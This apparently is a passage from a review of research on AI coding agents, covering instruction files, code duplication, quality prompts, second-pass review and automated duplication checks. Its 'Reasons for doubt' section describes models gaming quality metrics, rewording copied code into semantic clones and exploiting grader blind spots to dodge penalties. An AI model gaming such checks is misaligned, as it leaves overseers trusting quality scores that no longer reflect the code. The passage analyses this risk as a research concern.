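These examples show that missing knowledge causes some failures, but not how many. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) attributes some attempts that narrowly failed their tests to a lack of engineering skill instead. In one, the agent built the right optimisation but made a mistake in it. In another, it should have renewed a login token before the token expired, but it waited for a request to fail and then tried again. The second case is less clear, because a team could easily have an unwritten rule about when to renew tokens.

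### What instruction files change

The obvious remedy is to write the rules down, which many projects now do in an instruction file that the harness loads, usually named `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested these files with four agents, running on models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. It used 300 tasks from SWE-bench and 138 new ones from less well-known Python projects whose developers had written instruction files. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. Files the agents generated themselves lowered it by 0.5 points on SWE-bench and 2 points on the new tasks. Neither drop was significant, but these files also raised costs by 20% to 23%.

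The agents did follow the instructions. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. But general descriptions of the codebase didn't help them reach the right files sooner. For the library, a line such as "use `normalize_card` for every card number" would probably help more than a paragraph about what each folder contains.

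Khatri also found no clear benefit in tests of Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5. The experiment compared three conditions over 288 runs.

| What the agent received | Claude Code, % of runs passed | Codex, % of runs passed |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 53.3 | 58.8 |
| The full instruction file | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Pages to consult when needed | 55.6 | 52.9 |

With at most 17 tasks per agent, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Khatri estimates that it would have detected even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time. Instructions seemed to save time in one project, whose file warned that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set 2.44 times per attempt with the warning, compared with 3.67 times without it.

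Both experiments graded the code with tests, so they can't show whether instructions help agents reuse code or follow conventions.

In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents comply with instruction files. They collected 621 versions of these files from 268 projects, along with 6,541 commits that agents made under them. They turned individual instructions into small programs that checked whether a commit complied. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but compliance split sharply between instructions they followed consistently and ones they essentially never followed. A team therefore can't assume that a particular rule works just because agents obey most of the file.

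General advice about quality can also change how agents write code. Orlanski and colleagues reran some of the SlopCodeBench models with a prompt that listed wasteful patterns to avoid. Lower scores are better for both erosion and verbosity.

| Model | Prompt | Checkpoints passed, % | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | ordinary | 11.2 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | avoid waste | 11.2 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
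| GPT-5.4 | ordinary | 10.7 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4 | avoid waste | 9.2 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5 | ordinary | 14.8 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5 | avoid waste | 9.2 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The models could write tidier code than they did by default, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the whole gap. But GPT-5.5 passed fewer checkpoints with the new prompt, and in most cases the code still got worse as the program grew. A prompt that asked for a written plan first had similar but smaller effects on quality.

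### Costs that arrive after the agent has finished

An engineer who duplicates the card rule may have to fix the login page a year later. But an agent's work ends when it submits the change, and it usually starts the next task with no memory of the last one.

Juergens and colleagues found a fault in 7.5% of the groups of clones they examined. If such a fault takes four hours to trace and fix, a new duplicate adds roughly 18 minutes of expected repair work (0.075 × 240). Spending ten minutes looking for an existing function would then be worthwhile for the library's maintainers, but not for an agent judged only on the current task.

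This explanation is conjecture too. No experiment here compares agents that have to deal with the later problems their changes cause with agents that don't. Engineers often don't have to deal with those problems either, since they change jobs or hand their code to another team. *From Cosmetic to Structural* (Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg, 2026) cites a finding that only 26% of developers use tools to track technical debt and only 7% of organisations monitor it systematically.

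Training could bring some later costs forward by rewarding a model for a whole series of changes:

R = T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

Each T is the test result for one change, and γ sets how much the later ones count. This reward would discourage an agent from breaking things that later changes rely on, a problem that caused many of the failures in SWE-Maintain. It might do little about duplication. In SlopCodeBench, the share of duplicated lines had almost no correlation with the next pass rate, so a model would seldom lose reward for leaving a duplicate. To discourage duplication, the series would have to include changes like the library's new slash rule, where failing to update one copy makes a test fail.

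### Second passes and duplication checks

A simpler way to penalize poor code early is to check it before anyone merges it. Hagatulah and colleagues tested this on 24,620 solutions to programming competitions. An agent running on a small open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, tried to improve each file twice, once on its own and once with access to a tool that listed faults in the code and gave the code a CodeHealth score.

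| Result | C++ | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still passed its tests, without the tool | 62.1% | 77.2% | 82.4% |
| Still passed its tests, with the tool | 59.8% | 68.6% | 78.7% |
| Passed and scored better, without the tool | 17.6% | 33.6% | 34.4% |
| Passed and scored better, with the tool | 42.8% | 54.8% | 60.3% |
| Files where only the attempt without the tool fixed duplication | 83 | 148 | 19 |
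| Files where only the attempt with the tool fixed duplication | 256 | 955 | 49 |

The tool made the agent much better at removing duplication and other faults. Without it, the agent mostly renamed things. In Java, the tool raised the share of the agent's edits that split code out into new functions from 6% to 45%.

The agent also broke a lot of working code, both with and without the tool. It couldn't run the tests, because the researchers wanted to imitate a project with few of them. A team with good tests could discard the broken versions, though it would still pay for the tokens used to generate them. The agent used three to five times as many tokens with the tool as without it.

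The tool made a successful refactoring less likely in the files that most needed improvement, those with CodeHealth scores below about 5 for C++ and 7 for Python. The experiment also used only single files, so it did not test finding duplicate code elsewhere in a project.

A second pass can also remove unnecessary changes. *Refactoring Runaway* (2026) reports that 50% to 71% of the agent patches it examined contained at least one unnecessary or unsafe refactoring. In one patch, an agent running on GPT-4o wrote the right repair but also overwrote the line declaring the Java file's package, so the code didn't compile. A second pass by DeepSeek-V3.2 raised the share of patches that compiled from 19.75% to 29.62%, but solved only 1.26% of the tasks that had previously failed.

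Repeated review passes may find more problems. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026) describes a change to 189 files in a codebase of about 717,000 lines. In 31 review passes, the process found and corrected 201 problems before anyone ran the program, 116 of them in the code and the rest in the specification. The passes continued until two in a row found nothing, but they could have kept missing the same kind of fault. The paper also covers only a single case, with no comparison.

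An automatic duplication check could run on every pull request. If it used embeddings, it might catch `clean_card_number`, but it would also raise false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 new functions are duplicates, and the check flags 80% of them along with 10% of the others. It would flag 40 duplicates and 95 original functions, so only about 30% of its warnings would be right, and engineers would soon ignore them. An agent could first compare each flagged pair without getting tired, and pass on only the convincing ones.

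### Reasons to expect the gaps to close

Many of these faults are easy to describe once someone has noticed them. FrontierCode already grades the reuse of existing functions, and *SWE Atlas* (2026) includes refactoring tasks about duplicated and scattered logic, which average 18 tests and about 17 rubric items each. Voria and colleagues turned most of the instructions they considered observable into automated checks. If a program can detect a fault, an agent can correct it before a person sees it.

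Models differ widely in how often they duplicate code, which suggests that duplication isn't inevitable for language models. By the fifth request in RepoReuse, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash had reimplemented an existing function in 25% to 33% of the chains, depending on the harness, compared with 51% to 69% for the other three models. DeepSeek's model also passed the most tests, so its better reuse didn't make its code less correct. Scores on quality benchmarks also rose during 2026.

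New employees make similar mistakes. Annie Vella, an engineer at Westpac New Zealand, told LeadDev that people also rewrite a utility when they don't know that a colleague has already built one. They can learn about it by talking to each other. An agent can't learn through casual conversation with colleagues, but a team can give it some of the same knowledge. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* suggests that an agent could notice when a person keeps making the same correction, then draft a rule for the team to approve. The PRAXIS proposal is to attach such knowledge to the relevant code, so that the agent receives it whenever it works there, without having to realise that it needs help.

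### Reasons for doubt

Measures of quality are easier to game than tests. If a tool penalizes duplication by looking for copied text, a model can avoid the penalty by rewording the copy. Training would then only replace copied text with semantic clones, which are written differently but do the same thing. *CodeScaler* warns of this kind of problem when a learned score replaces tests.

Hagatulah found a milder version of this. As the agent broke up long Java functions, the number of functions with too many inputs rose from 1,080 to 4,825. The overall score still improved, partly because the same tool guided the agent and graded its work.

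Random grading errors are less of a problem than a consistent blind spot, which a model can learn to exploit. Suppose a grader flags 80% of real duplicates and 20% of original functions. With a penalty of 0.2 per flag, duplicates would lose 0.16 on average and original functions 0.04, so training would still favour reuse, only more slowly. Blind spots are harder to find when reviewers disagree, because there is no firm standard to check the grader against.

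Making code fit a program's architecture is probably the hardest problem to fix. Kelly Blincoe, a software engineering researcher at the University of Auckland, expects AI code to keep improving but told LeadDev that "architectural fit is still going to be a problem". An automated check can determine whether the login page calls `normalize_card`, but not whether the rule belongs in the registration page at all if that depends on a plan only two engineers have discussed. More capable agents could ask better questions about such plans, but the team would still have to answer them and keep the answers up to date.
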